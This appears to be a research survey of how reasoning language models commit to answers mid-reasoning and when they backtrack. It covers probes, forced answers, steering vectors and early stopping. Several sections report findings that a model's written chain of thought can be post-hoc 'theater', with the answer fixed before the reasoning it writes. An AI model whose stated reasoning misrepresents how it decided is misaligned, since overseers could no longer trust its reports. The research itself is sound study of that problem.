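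Reasoning can also help in ways that rereading can't. GPT-5 gained the most, 55 points, on the deer type, where at low effort it had done no better on the clear version than on the ambiguous one, so correcting a misparse can't explain most of that gain. More likely, the extra reasoning led the model to answer only from what the sentence states, which doesn't include what the man hunted. In their earlier study, Amouyal and colleagues found that simply prompting for written steps made no significant difference. To measure how much of GPT-5's improvement comes from rereading, researchers would have to compare free reasoning with plain repetition of the sentence, on both the ambiguous and the clear versions.

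## When a reasoning model's answer becomes fixed

Reasoning models, such as GPT-5, are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The answer may become fixed well before the model writes it, so researchers have developed several ways to determine when this happens.

### Four ways to date a commitment

The most direct method is to cut off the model's reasoning after some sentence, add the marker that normally ends it and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and let the model complete the phrase. Doing this after every sentence gives a series of forced answers, and the last change in the series is one possible estimate of when the answer became fixed. A second method uses the same cuts but records how probable each forced answer is, which shows changes in confidence even when the answer stays the same.

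Researchers can train a probe to predict the final answer from hidden states partway through the reasoning, without interrupting the model. They can then test whether those hidden states affect the answer by steering them towards a different one.

The four methods can give four different points at which the answer becomes fixed. In this invented trace, a model has to say which weekday falls 100 days after a Tuesday. The answer is Thursday, because 100 days is 14 weeks and two days.

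| Last sentence written | Forced answer | Its probability | Probe's probability for Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Wednesday | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 1. Seven goes into 100 fourteen times. | Wednesday | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 2. Fourteen weeks are 98 days. | Thursday | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 3. Two days are left, so it is Thursday. | Thursday | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 4. But does Tuesday count as day one? | Wednesday | 0.55 | 0.93 |
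| 5. No, so the answer is Thursday. | Thursday | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A probe with a threshold of 0.9 places the commitment at sentence 1. The probability of the forced answer rises most at sentence 3, and the forced answer last changes at sentence 5. Suppose also that steering towards "Wednesday" changes the final answer when applied at sentence 2, but not at sentence 1, because the model still works out the remainder after the earlier steering. By this test, the commitment comes at sentence 2, and the information the probe found at sentence 1 had not yet fixed the answer.

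### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, date the commitment by the largest rise in probability. If pᵢ is the highest probability the model gives to any answer after i sentences of reasoning, the commitment boundary is the sentence

i* = argmax (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)

They tested GPT-OSS 20B (an open OpenAI model), Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence usually jumped at one sentence instead of rising steadily. The jump often came after only 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning in Gemma, and after 43 to 68 per cent in GPT-OSS 20B. After the boundary, confidence never fell below the midpoint between its value with no reasoning and its value with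 the full reasoning. The relapse at sentence 4 of the invented trace would therefore be unusual.

Scalena and colleagues call the sentences after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. In many of these sentences, the model expresses doubt or rechecks the result. Reasoning before the boundary can affect the answer. In some traces, the model was first confident in a different answer, and these averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer.

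To test the two parts separately, the researchers raised or lowered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition problems by up to five. When they changed 20 per cent of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent when they changed the same share after it. When they changed half of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 27 per cent of runs for changes before the boundary and 72 per cent for changes after it.

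The comparison was uneven, though. When the researchers altered the early part, they removed everything after it, so the model had no later working to help it recover. They left the early working intact when they altered the later part, yet altering half of the later numbers still changed 28 per cent of the answers. Later sentences can evidently affect the answer, even if they normally just confirm it.

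The method also has limits that Scalena and colleagues acknowledge. A phrase that demands an answer pushes the model to settle on one when it might otherwise have kept deliberating, so the boundary marks what the model would say if it had to stop. They also excluded questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, where a very early commitment is most likely.

### Easy questions and hard ones

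Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) included such questions in *Reasoning Theater*, which studied two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the reasoning, they compared three predictions of the model's final choice among four options. These came from a probe, from forced answering, and from another language model that judged whether the text so far had indicated an answer. Probes that read a single position did little better than chance, so the researchers used probes that combine hidden states from many positions.

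On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recalling facts, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, well before the text indicated an answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90 per cent throughout. On a question about what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

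On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three predictions started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how much the probe's rate of improvement differed from the text reader's. A value near zero means that the text revealed the answer at about the same rate as the hidden states. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so that model's text and hidden states still revealed the answer at different rates on the hard questions.

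Difficulty also depends on the model. The researchers repeated the MMLU-Redux test on smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. This model had to work out answers that R1 could recall from memory.

### Answers encoded before any reasoning

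A model can sometimes find the answer while it is still processing the question. *MicroLens* (2026) converted hidden states from Gemma-3-4B's intermediate layers into word predictions. In one case where the model's final answer was "Canberra", that word was already the top prediction at the question mark from layer 25 of 34 onward, long before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this systematically on five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether a sentence contained an anachronism. A probe read the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. The score in the table is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing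 would score 0.5. The other columns show how often the answer changed when the researchers replaced correct reasoning with an ellipsis or with a slightly edited version that implied the opposite answer.

| Task | Probe score | Changed with no reasoning | Changed with wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
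| Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The anachronism results show that an answer can be present early without being fixed. The probe predicted the answer almost perfectly, and the models rarely needed any reasoning to reach it, yet wrong reasoning changed it more than half the time. The probe performed worst on logical deduction, but the models still usually gave the same answer without reasoning, so a weak probe doesn't prove that a model needed to write out its reasoning to reach the answer.

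Cox and colleagues then steered the models towards the other answer, using the direction the probe had found. This often changed the answer, and in nearly every case did so more often than equally large pushes in random directions. Sometimes the reasoning changed to support the new answer, as when one model wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion contradicted it. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

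Many of the steered responses were incoherent. The language model that classified them checked 200 and found both false statements and an illogical conclusion in 108. The researchers also steered at every position after the prompt, including those where the model wrote its answer. Some changes may therefore come from steering the answer's tokens directly, which would be weak evidence of a decision made before the reasoning.

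The same steering had a negligible effect on GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested. The probe's scores were lower than for the other models on every task except anachronisms, where the score exceeded 0.9. Even on that task, steering rarely changed the answer. The researchers suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write because reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers.

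Reasoning doesn't always overcome a poor first answer. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Qwen3-8B that the user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. The user has to drive because the car must be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, and letting it reason first barely helped.

Jo also used a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Just before the recommendation, it predicted "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, including 5 of the 6 that ended with "drive". On unrelated texts, it answered "walk" only 17 per cent of the time. But the model under study had written some text by then. At the start of the response, the prediction was "walk" in 6 of the 16 runs that ended with "walk". This rose to 10 just before the recommendation, but the increase was not statistically significant.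 These results are weak evidence that the model under study had settled on its answer before it began to reason.

### A definition based on the model's own probabilities

A probe can find information that the model itself doesn't use. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid this by defining commitment directly from the probabilities the model gives to a fixed set of answers. For a yes-or-no question, they list the ways of writing each answer, such as "Verdict: yes", and add up the probabilities of writing them next. They then calculate

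δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A positive δ means that the model prefers "yes", and a negative one that it prefers "no". The commitment time is the first token that meets three conditions:

- The model's preferred answer is the one it will eventually give.
- δ is at least 2 or at most −2, which corresponds to odds of about 7 to 1.
- The preferred answer does not change again before the answer appears in the text.

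The lead is the number of tokens between the commitment time and the first point where a program can identify the answer in the text. Letting the model continue from each point with its most likely tokens would be no use, because it would reproduce the text it had already written and always reach the same answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short arithmetic questions, using a response format that put the verdict last. On average, the model's preference settled between 17 and 31 tokens before the verdict. When the model had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, the verdict appeared after about 43 tokens and the preference settled about 17 tokens earlier, roughly 60 per cent of the way through. When it had to compare two sums, the preference settled within about the first 6 of 37 tokens. The model got 16 per cent of those comparisons wrong, and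 in most of these cases it had settled on the wrong answer before giving its verdict. The definition therefore identifies when the model settles on its own answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

The method's main weakness is that its estimate of when the model committed to an answer depends on which phrases the researchers list. It also requires knowing the final answer, so it can only make this estimate afterwards. Steering the hidden states changed δ but did not reliably change the answer the model wrote.

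### Why a decodable answer may not be a commitment

In November 2026, two papers challenged the use of probes to determine when a model commits to an answer. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, argues that decoding an answer early doesn't prove that the model currently prefers that answer, that the preference will persist through the next steps, or that the information the probe found causes the output.

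Dalton tested three training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, on four- or six-digit additions. Each stage wrote its own reasoning for 77 problems. Dalton cut the reasoning after each step and had all three stages answer immediately. Their answers were often correct at the start, but accuracy dropped sharply after the first steps, stayed low or unstable for much of the reasoning, and recovered near the end.

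Dalton counted an answer as committed once it was correct at a given cut and at every later one. Halfway through, between 0 and 18.8 per cent of cases were committed, depending on the length of the numbers and on which stages wrote and answered. 80 per cent of the way through, the range was still only 0 to 44.4 per cent. So a model can produce an answer before it reasons, then stop preferring it while working through the steps.

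These percentages probably understate commitment, because they track the correct sum rather than the answer the model eventually gave. A model that settled early on a wrong sum would never count as committed. Even at the end of the reasoning, only 40 to 84.4 per cent of cases counted as committed. The drop in the middle may be partly a side effect of the interruption. A model that has just written that 7 plus 8 makes 15 may respond to a request for the total with a number from that step, even if its hidden states still contain the full answer. Dalton acknowledges this problem, which applies to every study that uses forced answers.

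The experiment also doesn't directly show a probe finding a final answer that the model doesn't prefer. Dalton's probes could identify some of the carries, but they predicted the digits of the sum no better than always guessing the most common digit would. The Olmo models were not full reasoning models, since their developers had trained this version to be brief.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, raise a different problem. A probe that seems to find the final answer may only be detecting a word the model is about to write. They tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers, at points where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. Using the same hidden states of Qwen3.5-4B, one probe identified the upcoming candidate 96.6 per cent of the time (chance was about 23 per cent), while another identified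 the final answer only 22.1 per cent of the time (chance was about 19 per cent). Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

The probe could decode the final answer only when the model was about to write it. Its accuracy was at chance level, 18.2 per cent, sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, and 85.7 per cent one token before.

Han and colleagues also found a counterexample on MMLU questions. When Qwen3-8B reasoned at length, a probe detected the final answer far more strongly than the option about to appear. This supports Boppana and colleagues' finding that answers to recall questions become fixed early. But the model, task, positions and probe all differed from those in Han and colleagues' other experiment, so the researchers can't say which difference reversed the result.

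### Which tasks settle early

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted how often forced answers change in several Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models on four kinds of task. Many changes lasted only a sentence or two, so they also did a second count, limited to changes that lasted several sentences. In the invented trace, requiring an answer to hold for two sentences would remove the return to "Wednesday", so the last change would come at sentence 3 instead of sentence 5. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B.

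| Task | Answer never changed | Average changes | Average lasting changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 3.59 | 0.61 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 7.15 | 1.64 |

Overall, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 32 per cent of the problems, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The 32 per cent depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The model almost always kept its first choice on the 1,000 of the 3,500 problems that involved choosing a tool, but it changed its answer on about four out of five mathematics problems. On problems from the 2026 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, only about 16 per cent of the reasoning came after the last change, or 33 per cent counting only lasting changes.

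Models thus commit early most often when they can get the answer from the question in one step, as when recalling a fact, spotting an anachronism or choosing an obvious tool. Answers settle later when each step depends on the one before. This fits Dalton's additions and Xu and colleagues' parity task, where a probe could not find the answer until the model had counted the last digit.

Answers can also settle late when a problem has many correct solutions. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) cut off the reasoning on such problems at different points and had three models continue it. The share of continuations that reached the original solution typically didn't rise to 90 per cent until the cut came 40 to 80 per cent of the way through. The question alone doesn't determine which solution the model gives, so the choice depends partly on what the model tries first.

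Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the boundary depended mainly on the model and less on the task, which seems to conflict with this pattern. This may be because they excluded questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removed most of the contrast between easy and hard questions. The difference between Gemma and GPT-OSS 20B also shows that some models write much more than others after their answer becomes fixed.

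An early commitment can also be a mistake. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined a model's wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about images. The correct option was slightly ahead on average before the model began reasoning, but the wrong one took the lead within the first quarter of the reasoning and kept it. Because the analysis covered only errors, it doesn't show how often early commitments are wrong.

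### Stopping when the answer is settled

If the rest of the reasoning won't change the answer, a developer can save time and money by stopping the model early. Forcing an answer after every sentence would take too much compute, so researchers use probes to decide when to stop.

Boppana and colleagues report that stopping early saves up to 80 per cent of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Their detailed results for DeepSeek-R1 differ somewhat. Stopping once the probe was 95 per cent confident saved 68 per cent of tokens on MMLU-Redux, and stopping at 80 per cent confidence saved 50 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. In both cases, the model kept 97 per cent of the accuracy it achieved with full reasoning.

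Scalena and colleagues trained probes on mathematics problems to recognise when the model had reached its final answer. Stopping at the probe's signal shortened the reasoning by up to 55 per cent, but some of the savings reduced accuracy. For GPT-OSS 20B, stopping at the first positive signal saved 39 per cent of the reasoning on mathematics but kept only 89 per cent of the original accuracy. Waiting for five positive signals in a row saved 26 per cent and kept 98 per cent. On logic puzzles, which the probe had not been trained on, accuracy fell from 97 to 86 per cent for a saving of only 6 per cent.

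On tasks where answers settle late, accuracy falls quickly as more tokens are saved. When Datta and colleagues used one probe for all their tasks, saving about 500 tokens per problem lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 2.0 points on multiple-choice questions and 1.3 on mathematics. Saving about 1,000 tokens lowered it by 10.6 points on multiple-choice questions and 19.2 on mathematics.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) explains why deciding when to stop a model's reasoning takes more than an accurate forecast of whether its final answer will be right. Suppose a probe correctly predicts that a model has a 60 per cent chance of finishing with the right answer. More reasoning will probably hurt if the current answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right, but will probably help if that chance is 40 per cent. A developer therefore also needs to know how likely the current answer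 is to be right.

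## What makes a reasoning model change course

After reaching an answer, a reasoning model often checks it, tries another method or considers a different answer. Backtracking means abandoning a line of reasoning or a proposed answer for another. A model's text can sound like backtracking when it isn't. In the invented weekday trace, the model raised the possibility that Tuesday counted as day one, rejected it, and repeated the answer it had already given.

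### Counting changes of course

The simplest way to measure backtracking is to count words such as "wait" and "hmm". Another is to have a second language model label each sentence. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. GPT-4o labelled 63 per cent of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking, and "wait" appeared in 65 per cent of the sentences it labelled that way. The researchers themselves judged about 83 per cent of the "wait" sentences to be backtracking. GPT-4o had missed some of these, partly because it classed them as expressions of uncertainty.

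The word "wait" can also introduce several kinds of reasoning. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) identified features in the same model that make "wait" more or less likely. Some of these features led the model to start over. Others led it to recall facts, express uncertainty or double-check, none of which requires a change of course.

A model can change its method without changing its answer. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) instructed human annotators to count a switch from prime factorization to the Euclidean algorithm as a change in reasoning, though both methods find the same greatest common divisor. *First Try Matters* (2025) looked only at answers, and found that most of the reflections models write after their first candidate answer confirm it. In most cases, fewer than 2 per cent of these reflections corrected a wrong answer.

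In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) counted answer proposals in about 9,400 traces from three 32-billion-parameter models, on mathematics, science and general knowledge. An answer proposal is a sentence that gives an answer and could plausibly end the reasoning. The last two columns show how often the word after a proposal was "wait", "but", "hmm" or something similar.

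| Model | Proposals per trace | Traces with more than one answer | Doubt after an earlier proposal | Doubt after the last proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 10.2 | 15.6% | 60.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3 | 6.9 | 10.7% | 52.2% | 0.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 5.7 | 12.4% | 61.8% | 1.9% |

Expressions of doubt followed more than half of the models' earlier proposals, but about seven in eight traces contained only one proposed answer. Datta and colleagues found more frequent changes when they forced models to answer partway through, but forced answers include guesses that the model would never have proposed unprompted.

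### A signal that comes before "wait"

Ward and colleagues looked for whatever in the hidden states leads a model to backtrack. They computed a steering vector in four steps:

1. The distilled Llama model (one trained on another model's outputs) reasoned through 300 problems.
2. GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked.
3. The researchers recorded the hidden states in layer 10, from 13 to 8 tokens before each of those sentences. This is usually around the start of the previous sentence.
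4. They averaged these states and subtracted the average for all sentences, whether or not backtracking followed.

Because the states come from before the backtracking, the vector is more likely to capture a cause of it and not just the word "wait". Vectors from this earlier position also worked better than vectors from the backtracking sentence.

The researchers then ran the same traces through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which DeepSeek made the distilled one. They computed a second vector from its hidden states and added each vector to each model as it generated text.

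| Source of the vector | Effect on the base model | Effect on the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | More backtracking |
| Reasoning model | No backtracking | More backtracking |

The base model's vector worked about as well as the reasoning model's own. The two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means their directions are unrelated. The base model therefore already represents something that distinguishes the moments before backtracking, but only the reasoning model responds to it by backtracking.

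The base model's vector did not directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they caused less backtracking. Vectors computed from other kinds of sentence, such as deductions, also had much less effect. Random noise made the reasoning model write "wait" more often while its text stayed coherent, so some of the model's response to the vector may be a general reaction to disturbance.

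These results rest on counting keywords, which became less reliable as the steering grew stronger. At the strongest setting tested, GPT-4o classified only 48 per cent of "wait" sentences as backtracking, so the real increase in backtracking is probably smaller than the increase in keywords. The count would also have missed cases where a base model changed course without using the keywords.

The vector is also a poor detector of backtracking. In ordinary reasoning, hidden states often point partly in its direction, and the model sometimes backtracks when they don't. Ward and colleagues suspect that the vector is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

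### What reasoning training adds

If the base model already has the signal, training may mainly teach it when to act on that signal. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this idea for reasoning in general, including backtracking, checking results and setting subgoals. They sorted each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds and found a steering vector that produced each kind in the base model. The base model then wrote solutions while the reasoning model processed the same text. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's hidden state determined which vector to add.

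Steering closed about 76 per cent of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11 per cent when it was distilled. On school mathematics problems, one 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5 per cent alone and 95.5 per cent with steering, close to the 97.2 per cent of its version trained by reinforcement learning. Choosing the steering vectors at random removed most of the benefit.

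Steering recovered essentially nothing in one of the distilled pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama pair that Ward and colleagues studied. This fits their finding that the base model doesn't backtrack even when it receives the right signal. Distillation seems to have taught the distilled model the response itself, whereas reinforcement learning may mostly teach a model when to use responses it already has. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their method may have found worse vectors for the distilled models.

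### Confidence and the decision to stop

To test whether a model backtracks when it is unsure of its answer, Cheng and colleagues interrupted their three models after they proposed answers and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 9. They computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ones.

Adding or subtracting this direction at the end of a proposal changed how likely the model was to write a word such as "wait" next. Steering toward lower confidence raised that probability by 36 to 42 percentage points, and steering toward higher confidence reduced it by 22 to 34.

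The researchers also computed a commitment direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. It affected backtracking about as strongly as the confidence direction did but barely changed the confidence ratings. Subtracting it lowered the ratings by at most 0.6 points, compared with 3.3 to 5.2 for the confidence direction. The two directions were almost unrelated, so the confidence direction does more than control when the reasoning ends. It also reflects more than how far the reasoning has gone, because it kept 89 per cent of its effect on backtracking when the researchers recomputed it from high and low ratings at similar points in the traces.

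The text already in a model's reasoning also affects whether it changes course. Cheng and colleagues took proposals that models had originally gone on to doubt and added a confident sentence after them, such as "Therefore, my final answer is" followed by the answer. The added sentence made the models end their reasoning soon afterwards more often than steering a single token did, but steering was much better at preventing an immediate "wait".

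It is less clear how far models rely on this direction without intervention. In Olmo 3 and Qwen3, hidden states at final proposals tended to point further towards high confidence, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. In R1-Distill-Qwen, the correlation was zero. Models also sometimes stop without high confidence, with a remark about how long they have spent on the problem.

### Why less backtracking barely changes accuracy

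Cheng and colleagues continued to steer the models' confidence after an earlier proposal. Steering toward higher confidence shortened the remaining text by about 1,300 tokens on average and resulted in about four fewer proposals. Steering toward lower confidence added about 2,500 tokens and nearly five proposals. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points in any model.

This is partly because the researchers chose steering strengths that kept accuracy nearly constant. When they doubled the strength used to lower Qwen3's confidence, accuracy fell by 41 points. At moderate strengths, another reason is that most extra proposals repeat the same answer.

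Cheng and colleagues found that steering Olmo 3 towards higher confidence made it more likely to keep a proposed answer, whether or not the answer was right, so the effects on accuracy partly cancelled out. When the model proposed a wrong answer to a question for which it had found the right answer at some other point, it went on to finish with the right answer 16 per cent of the time without steering, 11 per cent with higher confidence and 18 per cent with lower confidence. When it proposed a correct answer to a question it sometimes got wrong, it switched to a wrong answer 7 per cent of the time without steering, 4 per cent with higher confidence and 9 per cent with lower confidence.

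Doubt may be more useful early in the reasoning. Weak steering towards confidence from the start shortened responses by 8 to 20 per cent but lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Olmo 3's score on the 2026 AIME fell from 80.8 to 75.8 per cent, though with only 30 problems this could be chance. Delaying the steering until the model had written 5,000 tokens avoided most of the loss in accuracy but shortened responses less.

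### Do written doubts match changes in belief?

Boppana and colleagues also used their final-answer probes to check whether written turning points are genuine. They counted reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking as turning points in DeepSeek-R1's responses to recall questions. Responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 per cent had 20 turning points per 1,000 reasoning steps, compared with 45 in the other responses.

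In one example, the model had to give the output of a line of Python 3 code. It first followed the rules of Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the option matching those rules rose to 90 per cent. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

The match is usually much looser than this. According to the paper's abstract, turning points occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in belief, but confident responses still had nearly half as many per step as the rest. The timing was also inconsistent. On recall questions, but not on graduate-level science questions, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. In GPT-OSS 120B, turning points tended to come before the shifts, so writing down a doubt may sometimes cause the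 change of belief. These patterns changed substantially with the choice of window and threshold.

The evidence supports a link between uncertainty and backtracking across whole responses, but it doesn't show that the model changed course at each "wait".

### Changing an answer without writing

Some experimental models can revise an answer before they write anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its hidden states through the same four layers repeatedly. Unlike an ordinary transformer, it can keep updating the hidden state at one position before it writes a token. Its developers varied the number of repetitions during training, so its output layers can turn the state after any repetition into proper next-token probabilities.

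Cui and Ye recorded these probabilities over 30 repetitions on 260 multiple-choice questions. When asked what kind of animal a starfish is, the model first spread its probability over the options, then favoured "fish" and finally switched to "echinoderm". They counted a switch as backtracking only if one option led for at least three repetitions in a row, and a different option later did the same and became the final answer.

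By this definition, the model backtracked in 32 per cent of cases, and its accuracy in those cases was 34 per cent higher than in the rest. In 72 per cent of the switches, it abandoned the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, and in the other 28 per cent it abandoned one of the other two wrong options. If it had abandoned wrong options at random, the most similar one would have made up a third of the switches.

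The model seems to begin with a superficial match and then replace it. But its new answer was correct only 52 per cent of the time, so nearly half of the switches led from one wrong answer to another. Cui and Ye conclude that the model is more accurate because it revises, but they did not prevent it from revising to see whether accuracy would fall. The questions on which it backtracks may differ from the others in ways that also affect accuracy.

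The probabilities took 54 per cent more repetitions to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When none of the options was correct, the model never settled firmly on one.

### One long search or many short attempts

Backtracking uses computation that a model could instead use for several independent attempts. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on Countdown and Sudoku, using small models trained from scratch. One model learned from complete records of a depth-first search, which follows one sequence of choices to its end, then returns to the last choice and tries the next option. It therefore learned to make mistakes and undo them. The other model learned only from correct solutions. At test time it made many attempts at each puzzle, and the puzzle counted as solved if any attempt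 was right.

Both models received the same amount of computation, which favours short attempts because each new token attends to all the tokens before it. One trace of 4,096 tokens involves about 8.4 million pairs of positions, while eight attempts of 512 tokens involve about 1.1 million in total.

Independent attempts solved more Countdown puzzles than backtracking did, but backtracking solved more Sudoku puzzles. Qin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the depth of the search. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes only three operations, so starting again loses little work. A hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill, and a fresh attempt discards every cell already filled correctly.

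To test this explanation, they joined two Countdown puzzles into a longer one, and the advantage of independent attempts shrank or reversed. They also filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku, which reduced the advantage of backtracking for a model with 38 million parameters, but results for a smaller model were inconclusive.

The training data also limited the backtracking Countdown model. It copied the search procedure in that data, including the inefficient parts, and the procedure solved only 57 per cent of puzzles. Making the model larger didn't help. The model trained on correct solutions found more efficient strategies and solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts. When the researchers left the last step of each search out of the training records, the backtracking model had to work out that step internally, and it did about as well as the model making independent attempts.

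Reinforcement learning on the same puzzles removed much of this disadvantage. The backtracking model then solved nearly 70 per cent of the test puzzles, more than the search it had imitated. The other model solved just over 40 per cent on its first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that extra attempts helped much less than before.

Independent attempts also depend on being able to recognise a correct answer, which is easy in Countdown because anyone can check the arithmetic. When Qin and colleagues instead chose the most common solution, making many attempts worked little better than making one. Voting is at a disadvantage in Countdown, because a puzzle can have several correct solutions that split the vote.

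Larger reasoning models don't always backtrack where it would help. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models that DeepSeek had trained on a mixture of direct and backtracking solutions. The models backtracked too much on factual questions, where backtracking lowered accuracy, and too little on counterfactual arithmetic, where it raised accuracy. Small changes to the first word of the reasoning could switch a model between direct and backtracking solutions, and which kind it used depended more on irrelevant wording than on the problem's structure.

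## Recovering from errors already written

When a reasoning model backtracks, its mistake stays in the text and can influence everything it writes afterwards. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and, at the time, Meta, argued that such mistakes make autoregressive models unreliable for long answers. He called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a lecture at Harvard.

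### The compounding-error argument

Let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is fully correct 37 per cent of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts.

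Even if the formula is right, it sets no fixed limit on length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned it round to find the longest task that a model can complete with a given probability of success s. If p is the probability of getting one step right, that length is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of one half, H is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999. Raising per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point makes the longest task ten times as long.

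Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a version of LeCun's slide that explicitly includes the independence assumption. The formula doesn't need that assumption, because if e is the chance of a first error given that everything so far is correct, the chain rule gives the same product.

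The third assumption matters most, and whether it holds depends on what counts as a correct answer. If only the final answer counts, the model that wrote "381" for 17 times 23 and then corrected it to "391" never left the set of correct answers. Then e is the rate of mistakes that the model never corrects, which may be far lower than the rate of visible mistakes. If every line has to be right, as in instructions that somebody follows while the model is still writing, a correction may come too late. A participant in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* raised a similar objection to the assumption, arguing that the probability of error can fall as well as rise because a model can revise a wrong estimate.

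Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. Let r be the probability that a model which is off track returns at the next step. The probability of being on track after n steps is then

P = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

The table uses e = 1 per cent.

| Chance of recovery per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
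| 1% | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 5% | 92% | 83% | 83% |

If recovery is possible, the probability levels off at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. Miranda proposes testing which formula better fits the success rates of real systems at different lengths, but gives no measurements.

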